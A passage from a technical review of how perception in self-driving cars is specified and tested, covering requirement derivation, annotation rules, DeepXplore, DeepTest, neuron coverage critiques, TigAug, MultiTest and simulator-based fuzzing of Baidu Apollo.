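Other researchers derive requirements from what the car has to do. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023) says the car must perceive an object if minimum rules of safe behaviour would require the car to act because of it. The calculation allows for uncertainty and does not assume a particular planner. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) recommends specifying the behaviour of the whole car first, then deriving pass-or-fail criteria for its AI components from system-level safety measures.

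Unlike trials with photographs, this approach can supply a distance. By the braking formula of Kaul and colleagues, a car at 50 km/h that detects a stationary pedestrian 50 metres ahead must brake gently, at about 2.1 m/s². If it detects the person at 25 metres, it must brake at about 4.6 m/s².

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) defines a requirement using both distance and the state of the camera. In its example, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away. A table lists the conditions in which this must hold, based on 22 sources of camera trouble, such as scratches, a misaligned lens, dirt, vibration and low light, each with two or three possible states. The table covers more camera faults than the human trials,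 which included bad focus but not scratches or a misaligned lens.

The number of combinations is a problem. After removing impossible ones, Shahbeigi and colleagues have five tables with 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows. Combining one row from each table in every possible way would give about 81 million conditions, and they leave choosing the most important ones to future work. Some of the definitions are also circular. They suggest calling a scratch "high" if it impairs object detection, but a network cannot be required to detect objects reliably in a state defined by its failure to do so. A threshold based on what humans can see would avoid this, because it does not depend on the network under test. Their paper is a proposal that uses illustrative expert judgements and includes no tests on a network.

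### Splitting a system requirement among components

Car makers buy much of their perception technology from suppliers, so they have to turn a goal for the whole car into requirements for each part. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, in *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, asked 19 specialists from five companies how they do this. They held seven group interviews of one and a half to two hours between December 2021 and April 2022, with product owners, system architects, machine-learning engineers, testers and safety engineers. They coded the transcripts by theme and discussed the findings with practitioners at a workshop. The researchers recruited participants through the Swedish car industry and their own contacts, and three of the nine authors worked for companies in the field. The study is therefore good evidence of the problems engineers meet, but not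 of how common those problems are elsewhere.

Seventeen of the 19 participants discussed breaking down requirements. Traditionally, engineers start with a safety goal, assign it to functions and divide it among ever smaller components. Participants said this works until they reach the neural network. One participant could estimate from a function how accurate perception had to be, but not how precisely annotators had to draw their boxes, because that depends on how the network responds to imprecise boxes. Another could specify an image's sharpness exactly, but found that sharpness had no simple relation to the network's performance.

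Some requirements were impossible to meet. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023), which analyses the same interviews, quotes a supplier whose customers demand that it "never miss a single pedestrian, ever". Engineers can make such a demand feasible by dividing it among several detectors that use different sensors and algorithms. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same person once in 10,000 cases. But if half of one detector's misses occur in conditions that also defeat the other, both will miss the same person about once in 200. Limiting each detector's misses is therefore not enough, and engineers also have to specify how often the detectors may fail together. For this reason, participants wanted redundant detectors to use different methods and, ideally, different training data.

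Many participants had stopped trying to write complete requirements in advance. They began with a rough set, ran the software through large collections of driving scenarios and refined their expectations as they saw what it did. This is practical, but makes it hard to tell when a collection is complete. One participant asked how to tell whether a dataset contained not only enough children but enough variety among them.

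### Specifying training data and labels

The instructions given to annotators partly specify what a trained network should do. The engineers whom Heyn and colleagues interviewed worried less about boxes that were a few pixels off than about annotators who put the same kind of object in different classes. At the workshop, consistency received the most votes of any annotation problem, and pixel precision received none. One participant said the instructions did not properly define whether unsure annotators should choose a label anyway or mark the object as unclear. According to the interviewees, annotation costs rise in proportion to the amount of data but exponentially with its quality, so a team with a fixed budget must choose between more labels and better ones.

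Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) found much the same problems a few years later when they interviewed 20 people from six companies and four research organisations for *RE for AI in Practice* between September 2024 and February 2025. Interviewees described instructions that left unclear whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian, and annotators who interpreted "mark only visible parts" differently. Teams often changed the rules partway through a project and sent finished batches back for correction. One data scientist said that fixing errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as labelling properly at the start.

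*A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025) proposes two documents to prevent such problems. The first is a card recording what the car maker, the supplier and the annotation company have agreed about the purpose of the data, the classes, the mix of road users, privacy rules, checks and who may change the instructions. The second is a set of individual rules, each with a trigger, an action, a reason and a test of whether the annotator has complied. For example, if a pedestrian's lower half is hidden, the annotator must draw the box around the estimated full body, including the feet, because the software that predicts the person's path needs the point where they touch the ground.

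Peng and colleagues work through an example of automatic emergency braking in cities. They classify anyone pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, so the woman in Tempe would have had an unambiguous label. A wheelchair user counts as a "rider" with an extra wheelchair label, because the prediction software would otherwise predict too high a speed. At least 10% of the road users must be in wheelchairs and at least 5% must be children. The customer may reject a batch of annotations unless it marks more than 99% of road users.

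Because of the quotas, a batch in which the annotators miss every wheelchair user scores at most 90% and fails. But if 5% of the road users are children, the annotators could miss almost one child in five and the batch would still pass, provided they missed nobody else.

Human sight limits these labels too. When an image is too blurry for annotators to tell an object's class, they are supposed to flag the image for review rather than guess. This keeps bad labels out, but if the reviewers discard such images, the network gets no training on conditions in which people struggle and it might do better.

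Peng and colleagues checked their proposal against 18 known types of annotation error and judged that it addresses at least one cause of each. Of the 44 causes, the card covers 29 and the individual rules cover 18, which suggests that many errors begin with poor agreement between companies rather than careless drawing. However, Peng and colleagues made this assessment themselves, on a simplified case, and have not yet measured whether using the documents reduces annotators' errors.

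### Requirements that go out of date

A good specification can become outdated as the car changes. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, use the term "requirements debt" for the backlog that builds up when engineers change a system faster than they update and recheck its requirements. They interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. In their account, a retrained model may gain abilities that no written requirement covers, such as predicting where an object will go, so nobody sets a pass mark for them. A new camera or lidar changes the resolution, range or field of view that older requirements were based on, and if engineers postpone recalibrating sensor fusion, it keeps using outdated values. Safety tests also increasingly differ between countries, so companies must maintain several versions of the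 same requirement.

Saeeda and Abraham name more than a dozen kinds of debt and support most of them with only one or two quotations, so their study describes how requirements fall behind better than it shows how often they do. The thresholds from human trials can fall behind too. Hu and colleagues expect them to hold for other images of similar scenes from cameras with the same resolution and image quality, so a company that changes its camera would have to measure them again.

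## Generating test images and measuring neuron coverage: DeepXplore and DeepTest

Engineers need test images of the conditions a network must handle, but ordinary driving footage contains few of the rare ones. In 2017, researchers at Columbia University and their collaborators built two tools that alter driving photographs to find mistakes. DeepXplore changes a photograph until several networks give different outputs for it. DeepTest adds effects such as rain and fog, which should hardly change how a car steers. Both tools also try to activate as many of a network's neurons as possible, which is meant to test more of what the network has learned.

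The driving networks in both studies are end-to-end, combining perception with control, and their only output is a steering angle. Testers therefore cannot tell from a wrong angle whether the network misperceived the bend or perceived it correctly and steered badly.

### Making networks disagree

Differential testing means running several programs that do the same job on the same input and comparing their outputs. Programmers had long used it to find bugs in compilers before *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) applied it to neural networks. If two networks steer left on a photograph and a third steers right, at least one is probably wrong, so testers can detect a likely error without labelling the photograph.

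DeepXplore starts with an image on which all the networks agree. It picks one network at random and changes the pixels to increase this total:

(sum of the other networks' confidence in the original answer) − λ₁ × (the chosen network's confidence in it) + λ₂ × (output of an inactive neuron)

A neuron is a small computing unit in a network, and it counts as active when its output exceeds a threshold. The last term steers the search towards neurons that no earlier test has activated, so that the tests do not keep exposing the same weakness. The tester sets λ₁ and λ₂ to balance the three aims.

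Suppose three classifiers are each 90% confident that a photograph shows a car, and the inactive neuron's output is 0. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1, the total is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. After some changes to the pixels, the other two classifiers are 80% confident, the chosen one is only 20% confident, and the neuron's output is 0.5. The total is now 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.05 = 1.45, and the chosen classifier no longer recognises the car. The software finds these changes by calculating how each pixel affects the total, changing all the pixel values slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeating. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights instead of the image.

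Without limits, this search could turn a street image into noise, so DeepXplore allows only three kinds of change. It can lighten or darken the whole image, alter one small rectangle as if something covered part of the lens, or add tiny black patches that imitate dirt. It has no other filter for unrealistic images.

Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks on five datasets, which covered driving images as well as other data such as handwritten digits and malicious software. The three driving networks were variants of Nvidia's DAVE-2 design, trained on about 101,000 frames from Udacity's public self-driving competition. Starting from 2,000 photographs and changing only the lighting, DeepXplore found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 disagreements for the three networks. In one example, a network correctly steered left on the original photograph but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker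 version.

These counts show that disagreements are easy to produce, but they don't measure how often the networks would fail on a road. Some disagreements may be false alarms, because two different steering angles can both be safe, and Pei and colleagues did not count how many were. The method also misses any mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues consider this unlikely because developers usually build and train their networks independently. But the driving networks in their study had similar designs and learned from the same frames, so shared mistakes are quite plausible.

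DeepXplore tested whether retraining improves accuracy, but only for classifiers of handwritten digits. It added 100 generated images to the training data, labelled each by majority vote among the networks, and trained the networks for five more rounds. Accuracy improved by 1–3% more than with the same number of random or conventional adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to fool a network. This is weak evidence about steering, where a majority vote could train every network on the same wrong angle.

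### Rain, fog and a limit on the steering angle

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) needs only one network. It alters photographs in nine ways: changing the brightness or contrast, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotating or blurring the image, and adding fog or rain with Photoshop filters. Small changes of this kind should leave the correct steering angle almost the same, so testers can use this as a metamorphic relation.

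Requiring exactly the same angle would cause many false alarms, because a car can safely follow slightly different paths. Tian and colleagues therefore allow an error in proportion to the network's usual one:

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ × MSE

Here θ̂ is the angle the human driver chose when the camera took the original photograph, and θₜ is the network's angle for the altered version. MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered photographs, and λ is a tolerance the tester sets. The relation needs no new labels because the driving log already contains θ̂.

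Tian and colleagues tested Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which placed second, third and sixth in the Udacity competition. The paper gives steering angles on a scale where 1 is 25 degrees, and reports an MSE of 0.06 for Chauffeur. DeepTest allows a squared error of up to λ times the MSE, which is 0.30 when λ = 5. If the MSE is on the same scale as the angles, the network's angle can differ from the human driver's by 0.55, or almost 14 degrees, before DeepTest reports a failure, so it misses a lot of bad steering.

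A stricter limit, meaning a smaller λ, produces far more reported failures. For the simple changes, which exclude rain, fog and combinations, DeepTest reported 23,391 failures with λ = 1, 330 with λ = 5 and only 3 with λ = 10. Tian and colleagues offer no safety argument for the choice of λ.

Some altered images require a different steering angle, for example after a rotation of 30 degrees. To exclude these, Tian and colleagues counted a simple change only if the network's average error on the altered images stayed close to its error on the originals. This filter removes meaningless rotations, but it also removes realistic blur that causes large errors on most images, because a high average error can come from either an invalid test or a faulty network. They did not apply the filter to rain, fog or combined changes.

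With λ = 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 failures. Tian and colleagues checked them by eye and judged 130, or about 2%, to be false alarms. But 4,112 of the failures came from one network, Rambo, in artificial fog. These may well reflect a single weakness, so the total is not a count of separate defects.

Retraining on altered images reduced errors on similar images. Tian and colleagues added rain and fog to one recording, retrained Epoch on two thirds of the altered images and tested it on the rest. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, and it did not get worse on the original images. However, the training and test images came from the same drive and had the same Photoshop effects, so the network may have learned to cope with those effects on that road rather than with real fog.

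### What neuron coverage counts

DeepTest also searches for combinations of changes. It applies two random changes to a photograph and checks whether the result activates any new neurons. If so, it keeps the image, tries those changes again sooner and continues from the altered image. After a set number of failed attempts, it moves on to another photograph. The score that guides this search is neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced with DeepXplore:

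neuron coverage = neurons active for at least one test image / all neurons

The guided search raises neuron coverage efficiently. In the part of Chauffeur that processes single images, 100 original photographs activated 46% of the neurons. Applying seven kinds of change to each photograph, at ten strengths per kind, produced 7,000 images and raised coverage to 75%. The guided search reached 88% with 254 images.

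A network with four neurons shows how little a high score may mean. Suppose a neuron is active when its output exceeds 0.5, and a tester tries three images:

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Bowl of fruit | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 75% |
| White wall | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 100% |

The three test images reach full coverage even though none of them shows a pedestrian, and adding photographs of pedestrians could not raise the score. The four neurons also have 16 possible combinations of active and inactive states, and these images produce only three. The network might fail on one of the other 13. Coverage also depends on the threshold. At 0.85, the same images activate only neurons 1 and 4, so coverage is 50%.

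Real networks are harder to cover, but only slightly when a tool can alter the images. Pei and colleagues found that running the networks on ten random driving photographs executed every line of their code but activated less than 4% of their neurons at a threshold of 0.75. They concluded that neuron coverage is a much better measure than code coverage. Yet DeepXplore started from only 12 driving photographs, too few to represent even one city's streets in different weather, and took 10 to 12 seconds to generate images that activated all the neurons outside the fully connected layers. Pei and colleagues excluded those layers because some of their neurons are very hard to activate.

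### Does higher coverage find more failures?

Tian and colleagues showed that neuron coverage varied with the steering angle, with a rank correlation of 0.78 for Epoch but only about −0.1 for the other two networks. This early evidence did not directly address whether images with high coverage are more likely to reveal mistakes.

Pei and colleagues tested digit classifiers with and without the coverage term. In one run, adding the term raised coverage only from 69.4% to 70.6% and reduced the number of disagreements from 871 to 776, but the average change to the images rose from 238 to 283. They interpreted the larger changes as greater diversity, though larger changes can also mean more distorted images.

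Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran a more direct test in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified two standard algorithms for creating adversarial images by adding a term that rewards spreading activity more evenly across the neurons. By varying the weight of this term, they produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each, with different levels of coverage. They used eight networks, including two of DeepXplore's steering networks, and four activation thresholds.

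For each test set, they measured the share of images on which the network failed, how natural the images looked according to two automatic scores, and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the possible classes. For the steering networks, they treated each 2-degree interval of steering angle as a class. They then calculated how each of these three properties correlated with coverage, which gave 64 correlations per property.

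| Property | Strong positive correlations (of 64) | Negative correlations (of 64) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness | 1 | 44 |
| Evenness of answers | 3 | 21 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues found that, for one steering network and one algorithm, the correlation between coverage and failures ranged from 0.30 to −0.45, depending only on the activation threshold. They counted a correlation of 0.7 or more as strong. A tester could reach opposite conclusions about the same network by changing the threshold. In the same series, at a threshold of 0.2, the search activated neurons by making the photographs less realistic, and coverage had a correlation of 0.97 with a score for how far the images departed from the originals.

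Harel-Canada and colleagues also examined how raising neuron coverage biases a network's predictions. They started with equal numbers of each handwritten digit and altered the images to raise coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of them as the digit 8, a class that activates many neurons anyway. For a pedestrian detector, the same bias would skew the test set towards whichever objects activate the most neurons.

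They also ran the published code of DeepXplore and DeepTest and found that many of the generated driving images were completely white but still had their original steering angles as labels. No driver could choose the right angle from a white image, so any failure on it is a false alarm. This does not fit well with the 2% that Tian and colleagues found by eye, although the two groups may not have examined the same images.

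One weakness of the experiment is that the adversarial algorithms are already designed to make the network fail, and the added term competes with that objective. As the term's weight increased, the algorithms' average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. Any competing objective would probably cause some of this fall, so the study is better evidence against using coverage to generate images than against using it to assess images collected on the road. Harel-Canada and colleagues draw a similarly limited conclusion, warning against making neuron coverage the objective of a search but not calling it useless.

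Other studies cast doubt on more uses of neuron coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes the failures found in earlier work mostly to the adversarial search rather than to high coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication study, repeatedly generated images and retrained networks on them, and found that the networks' quality did not rise steadily with the coverage of their training data.

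### Repairing coverage, or measuring surprise instead

Supporters of coverage have replied mainly by designing better versions of it. Some versions divide each neuron's output into ranges and count how many the tests reach, while others count the most active neurons in each layer. Neural Coverage (NLC), proposed in 2023, measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together, without using thresholds. Only NLC met all eight requirements its developers listed for a good measure, and they reported that it outperformed the older measures.

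Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, found that NLC lacks properties that testers assume a coverage measure has. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, so the score falls although the tester has tried more images. NLC's developers avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. The four tests score 100 if the larger outputs come first and 62.5 if they come last. In experiments, changing the order reduced the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop.

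Kim and colleagues also dispute the evidence for NLC, which relies on the assumption that a more diverse set of tests should always have higher coverage. Their criticism is a partial defence of the older measures, because a count of active neurons never falls when a test is added and does not depend on the order of the tests. They want to improve coverage measures rather than abandon them.

Surprise adequacy takes a different approach. It measures how much a network's response to an image differs from its responses to the training images. One version uses the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how unusual a set of values is:

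surprise = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

Here, a is the list of neuron outputs for the test image, and μ is the list of their averages over the training images. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each neuron's output varies and which neurons' outputs tend to rise and fall together. For a single neuron, the formula gives the number of standard deviations between its output and its average. If the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.1, an output of 0.5 has a surprise of 1 and an output of 0.8 has a surprise of 4.

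With several neurons, the formula can also detect unusual combinations of outputs. Suppose two neurons usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both outputs are one standard deviation above their averages, the surprise is only about 1.0. If one is one standard deviation above its average and the other is one below, the surprise is about 4.5, although neither output is unusual by itself. Neuron coverage would miss this combination because it measures each neuron separately.

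A tester can use surprise to select images from a large collection, since unusual ones are more likely to show something the network has not learned. The tester can also divide the range of surprise into intervals and count how many the tests reach, a measure called surprise coverage. As with neuron coverage, a higher score does not necessarily mean better tests, since even a white image may be extremely surprising. Low surprise does not mean that the network is right, either. If annotators never labelled wheelchair users in the training images, a wheelchair user the network misses may still produce a familiar response.

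Another option is to measure coverage of the inputs instead of the neurons. Input Domain Coverage, described by Kim and colleagues, uses a second network to compress images into a small set of features and counts how many combinations of features the tests include. It correlates strongly with the number of faults found. Its value for self-driving cars would depend on whether those features correspond to anything that matters for driving.

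### Traffic lights

More recent tools for testing driving systems often don't use neuron coverage and put more effort into the test images. *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests networks that detect traffic lights and identify their colour. Because these networks have a separate output, a failure is clearly a perception failure.

TigAug makes 12 kinds of change to photographs of traffic lights. Seven imitate weather or camera problems, including snow, lens flare and motion blur, and should not change the detector's output. The other five alter the traffic lights themselves, and the output should change to match. For example, TigAug can cut out a red light, recolour it green, turn it upside down so that the lit lamp is at the bottom, and blend it back into the photograph. The detector should then report a green light in the same place. TigAug can also move, add, rotate or shrink lights,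 and it updates the labels automatically.

Lu and colleagues tested four detectors on two public datasets containing about 46,500 photographs. Mean average precision (mAP) fell by an average of 39.8% on the altered images. The largest falls, about 64% each, came from rotating a light by 90 degrees and adding motion blur. The motion blur result applies more widely because any moving car can encounter blur, while rotated lights matter only if the ODD includes places that mount their lights that way.

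Two graduate students inspected the altered versions of the larger dataset for unrealistic images, with a third settling disagreements during a trial phase. The work took two person-months. On average, they judged 27.9% of the images for each kind of change to be unnatural. The share was below 10% for rain, motion blur, shrinking, overexposure and underexposure, but between 32% and 56% for the other seven. The added snow and fog often hid the traffic light even from people. By the standard of Hu and colleagues, a detector should not have to pass a test on such images.

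Lu and colleagues did not count false alarms separately, and the 27.9% is not a false-alarm rate, because a detector can give the right answer on an unnatural image or fail on a natural one. When they removed the unnatural images, the detectors' scores fell less, so the headline figure of 39.8% somewhat overstates the detectors' weakness.

Retraining on altered images raised mAP by 67.5% on other altered images but hardly changed it on real ones. On real images from the larger dataset, YOLOv5's mAP was 0.615 both before and after retraining. Lu and colleagues consider this a success because the detector gained robustness without losing accuracy. But the detector may simply have learned to handle the software's version of fog and blur. The two datasets include varied light and weather, yet on their real photographs three of the detectors gained on average only 1.4% on one dataset and 6.4%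 on the other, and the fourth became slightly worse. A tester would need enough real photographs of traffic lights in fog to score them separately and decide between these two explanations.

Removing the unnatural images before retraining made little difference. A company could therefore generate training images, at 0.88 seconds each, without inspecting them. It would still need to inspect any images it uses as evidence of how often a detector fails.

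### Generated weather

Image-generating networks can imitate fog more realistically than a layer of grey does. DeepRoad, an early tool based on such networks, redrew driving photographs in rain or snow. It used a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that DeepRoad exposed new faults without using neuron coverage.

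*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu, Stocco and Tonella, 2025) uses diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, to redraw a driving simulator's output with weather and surroundings that the simulator lacks. The tests run at system level, so a test fails when the car leaves its lane or crashes, rather than when a steering angle falls outside a tolerance.

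A generator that redraws the whole scene can also move the road, in which case the original steering angle would no longer be correct. Baresi and colleagues screen for this automatically with semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns each pixel to a class such as road or sky. They can therefore check thousands of images without months of inspection. But the segmentation network is also a perception network, and it may make mistakes in the same unusual weather that the test is meant to explore.

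## Testing lidar and sensor fusion: Baidu Apollo and MultiTest

DeepXplore and DeepTest alter camera images, but many driving systems also depend on lidar. In early 2018, two software-testing researchers, Zhou and Sun, applied a similar idea to the lidar software of Apollo, the open-source ADS of the Chinese technology company Baidu. They added random points to lidar recordings of real streets, outside the area where a car can drive, and counted the obstacles that Apollo detected before and after. In some recordings, Apollo no longer detected cars and pedestrians on the road.

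### Random points outside the road

Apollo uses a detailed map to mark a region of interest, which covers the roads and junctions around the car. According to Baidu's specification, a filter then removes every lidar point outside this region, including those from buildings and trees. A neural network groups the remaining points into obstacles, and another component draws a box around each one. Zhou and Sun tested the filter, the neural network and the box-drawing component, but not the tracker.

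The filter's specification implies a simple metamorphic relation. If a tester adds points outside the region to a lidar frame, then

O ⊆ O′

where O is the set of obstacles that Apollo detects in the original frame and O′ the set it detects in the altered one. Every obstacle in the first set should also be in the second, because a speck of dust beyond the pavement has no bearing on a pedestrian in the road. Zhou and Sun checked only whether the number of obstacles fell, which was easier to program. This undercounts the errors, since a lost pedestrian goes unnoticed if a false obstacle appears elsewhere in the same frame.

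| Points added | Frames tested | Frames with fewer obstacles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 27 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 121 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 335 | 33.5% |

A frame normally contained more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition was less than 1% of the data. Apollo stopped detecting some obstacles of all four types it distinguished: cars, pedestrians, cyclists and unknown objects. In one frame, ten extra points were enough to make it miss a pedestrian.

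The percentages are the proportion of frames in which at least one obstacle was lost, not the chance of missing a particular pedestrian. The tracker might also have kept track of an obstacle that went undetected for a single frame. The experiment therefore reveals a defect in detection but doesn't show that a car would have driven differently.

Zhou and Sun reported the problem to Baidu on 10 March 2018, eight days before the crash in Tempe. Baidu's perception team replied the day after the crash, acknowledging the problem with the words "It might happen" and suggesting that the network be retrained on altered data. But if the filter had worked as specified, the network would never have received the extra points, so retraining alone would not explain why they reached it. The Tempe crash was a different kind of failure, because Uber's software detected the woman but failed at later steps.

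The recordings date from September 2017, and Baidu published them for Apollo 1.5, so the failure rates apply to very early software. But the test is still useful, because engineers can repeat it on any later version without labelling any frames.

### Keeping camera and lidar consistent

Zhou and Sun could alter the lidar data alone because they tested a part of Apollo that uses only lidar. Systems that fuse camera and lidar data are harder to test this way. If a tester pastes a car into the camera image but not into the point cloud, the two inputs contradict each other, and neither reporting the car nor ignoring it is clearly wrong.

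An inserted car must have the same position, size and heading in the camera image and the lidar point cloud. It must also hide whatever is behind it, which means covering the right pixels in the image and removing the points in the car's lidar shadow, the area behind it that the laser cannot reach. The density of points on the car must also match its distance. Lidar sends out its beams at fixed angles, so a car 40 metres away reflects about a quarter as many beams as the same car at 20 metres.

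*MultiTest* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that inserts computer models of cars into real recordings under these constraints. The recordings come from KITTI, a public driving dataset with labelled objects, and the 1,674 car models come from a library of 3D shapes.

MultiTest first uses a network to pick out the lidar points that belong to the road surface. It joins these points into a mesh, from which it samples positions and headings for the new car. A flat plane fitted to the ground would be simpler but could include pavements and central reservations. MultiTest rejects any position where the car would overlap an existing object.

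It then renders the car once for each sensor. A virtual lidar with the same settings as KITTI's sends out rays and records where each first hits the car. The software drops a few of these points at random and shifts the others slightly to imitate measurement noise. A virtual camera with the real camera's calibration produces the matching image, and a network adjusts the car's colours to suit the light in the scene. Finally, the software removes the lidar points behind the car and orders overlapping objects in the image by distance.

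To measure consistency, Gao and colleagues projected each car's lidar box onto the image and calculated its IoU with the car's image box. The average was 0.82 for MultiTest, 0.30 when they copied cars from other recordings, and 0.01 when they combined two existing tools, one for cameras and one for lidar. Sixteen participants, seven of whom had worked on autonomous driving for more than two years, ranked MultiTest's scenes as more natural than those from three simpler versions of the method.

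### Searching for difficult scenes

MultiTest uses a metamorphic relation as its oracle: after the insertion, the system should detect the same objects as before, plus the new car. Boxes often shift slightly, so the tool compares AP instead of requiring identical output. It also excludes any object that the new car hides by more than 90%, since it would be unfair to expect a detector to find it.

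The tool doesn't keep every scene it creates. It calculates a fitness score, which is higher for more serious errors:

fitness = 0.5 × missed + 0.25 × false + 0.25 × misplaced

Each missed object adds 1 − d/D to the first term, where d is its distance and D the lidar's maximum range. A false detection adds the same amount multiplied by the detector's confidence. The last term is 1 minus the IoU of the worst-placed box.

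Suppose the range is 120 metres and a system misses a car at 12 metres, reports a nonexistent car at 60 metres with 80% confidence, and places another box with an IoU of 0.6. The terms are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, so the fitness is 0.45 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.65. MultiTest keeps an inserted car only if it raises the fitness, and then tries to add another, up to three per scene.

Gao and colleagues tested three fusion systems of different designs, one lidar detector and one camera detector, all published between 2018 and 2020. They started from 200 KITTI scenes and compared the guided search with random insertion. For the four systems that produce three-dimensional boxes, the averages per system were:

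| | Random insertion | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AP (percentage points) | 9.0 | 22.8 |
| Missed objects | 72 | 108 |
| False detections | 45 | 50 |
| Misplaced boxes | 35 | 36 |

The extra errors that the guided search found were mainly missed objects, which have half the weight in the fitness score. Many of these errors may share a single cause, as with DeepTest's failures in fog.

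To retrain each system, Gao and colleagues generated 1,000 scenes, added 200 to the original training data and tested on the other 800. Retraining raised average AP on the 800 test scenes from 69.1% to 86.2%. Scenes from random insertion raised it to 84.1%, so most of the benefit came from consistent data rather than the search. The inconsistent scenes from the two combined tools hardly helped, and reduced one fusion system's AP for three-dimensional boxes from 58.0% to 49.9%.

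As with the traffic-light tool TigAug, the systems may have learned to recognise MultiTest's images rather than to handle real traffic better. MultiTest also inserts only cars, so its results don't cover pedestrians, and it works on single frames, so it cannot test tracking. Room for an extra car is hardest to find on crowded streets, where one vehicle often hides another.

### From missed obstacles to collisions

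A simulator calculates both kinds of data from the same virtual scene, so they match. It also allows system-level testing. In *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) used the LGSVL simulator to test Apollo 7.0, which Baidu released in December 2021. Their tool, SimsV, looks for scenes in which Apollo's perception fails and then checks whether the failure leads to bad driving.

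SimsV starts with a scene containing one obstacle and changes it step by step by adding, removing, moving or rotating an obstacle, swapping two of them, or changing one's speed. In three series of 300 short simulations, using the camera, the lidar or both, it favoured scenes that activated new neurons. In a fourth series, which used both sensors, it favoured scenes in which Apollo missed more obstacles. The search for new neurons raised coverage of the lidar network only from 81% to 83%. It placed most obstacles to the left of the car, while the search for missed obstacles spread them around the car. These results are further evidence that neuron coverage is a poor guide to perception failures.

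Apollo performed best with both sensors, but it still missed many obstacles. In half of the neuron-guided simulations with fusion, average recall was 0.6 or lower, although no scene had more than three obstacles. Pham and colleagues also found that Apollo detected the median car in 80% of frames but the median pedestrian in only 30%.

Pham and colleagues then chose simulations with several errors close to the car or its path and let them run for up to 45 seconds. They report 11 simulations with bad outcomes, but the outcomes they list add up to 13: eight collisions, one unnecessary stop and four cases where the car ended up in the wrong lane or missed its destination. They did not extend all 1,200 simulations, so these numbers don't measure how often a perception error causes a crash.

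In one case, Apollo never detected a deer crossing the road and drove into it. When the researchers replaced the deer with a pedestrian of ordinary height, the car did not crash, which suggests that the missed detection caused the first collision. In another case, Apollo detected a pedestrian in time and planned a path around them, but then lost them for a few frames and planned a new path as if nobody were there. Over four seconds, it detected the pedestrian in 45% of frames. Detection became reliable only about half a second before the collision, too late to stop. As in the Tempe crash, the software repeatedly received evidence of the person but did not use it consistently.

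The wrong-lane cases also involved planning faults. Apollo detected a pedestrian late but slowed down in time. It then followed the person instead of waiting for them to pass, which took it off its route and in one case onto the pavement. Better perception might have prevented the situation, but a planner that waited would have handled it safely even with the late detection. Other perception errors, such as missing a parked car behind Apollo, usually don't affect the driving.

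The choice of software limits these results. LGSVL could not supply Apollo with simulated radar, so the tests left out a sensor that might have detected some of the missed obstacles. All the scenes used a digital copy of one street in Sunnyvale, California, and the simulator had only 11 pedestrian models. Apollo may have scored low on pedestrians partly because these models look different from the real people its networks were trained on. Baidu had already released Apollo 8.0 by the time the researchers wrote their paper.

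Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, examined the link between missed objects and bad driving on a real car. They first applied 31 kinds of lidar disturbance to a recording and measured the share of the original detections that remained. Then, as a Volkswagen Passat drove at 20 km/h along a street with parked cars, they added to its live data the disturbances that their software could compute fast enough. Two of the detailed snow simulations took more than 20 seconds per frame, which was far too slow.

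Detection losses on the recorded data correlated only weakly with driving failures, with a rank correlation of 0.40 across all the lidar tests. Removing points at random and removing whole laser beams each left about three quarters of the detections intact. With points removed at random, the car finished the route even at the highest strength, but with beams removed, it collided at two of the three strengths. Impulse noise left 96% of detections intact, yet the car failed at every strength.

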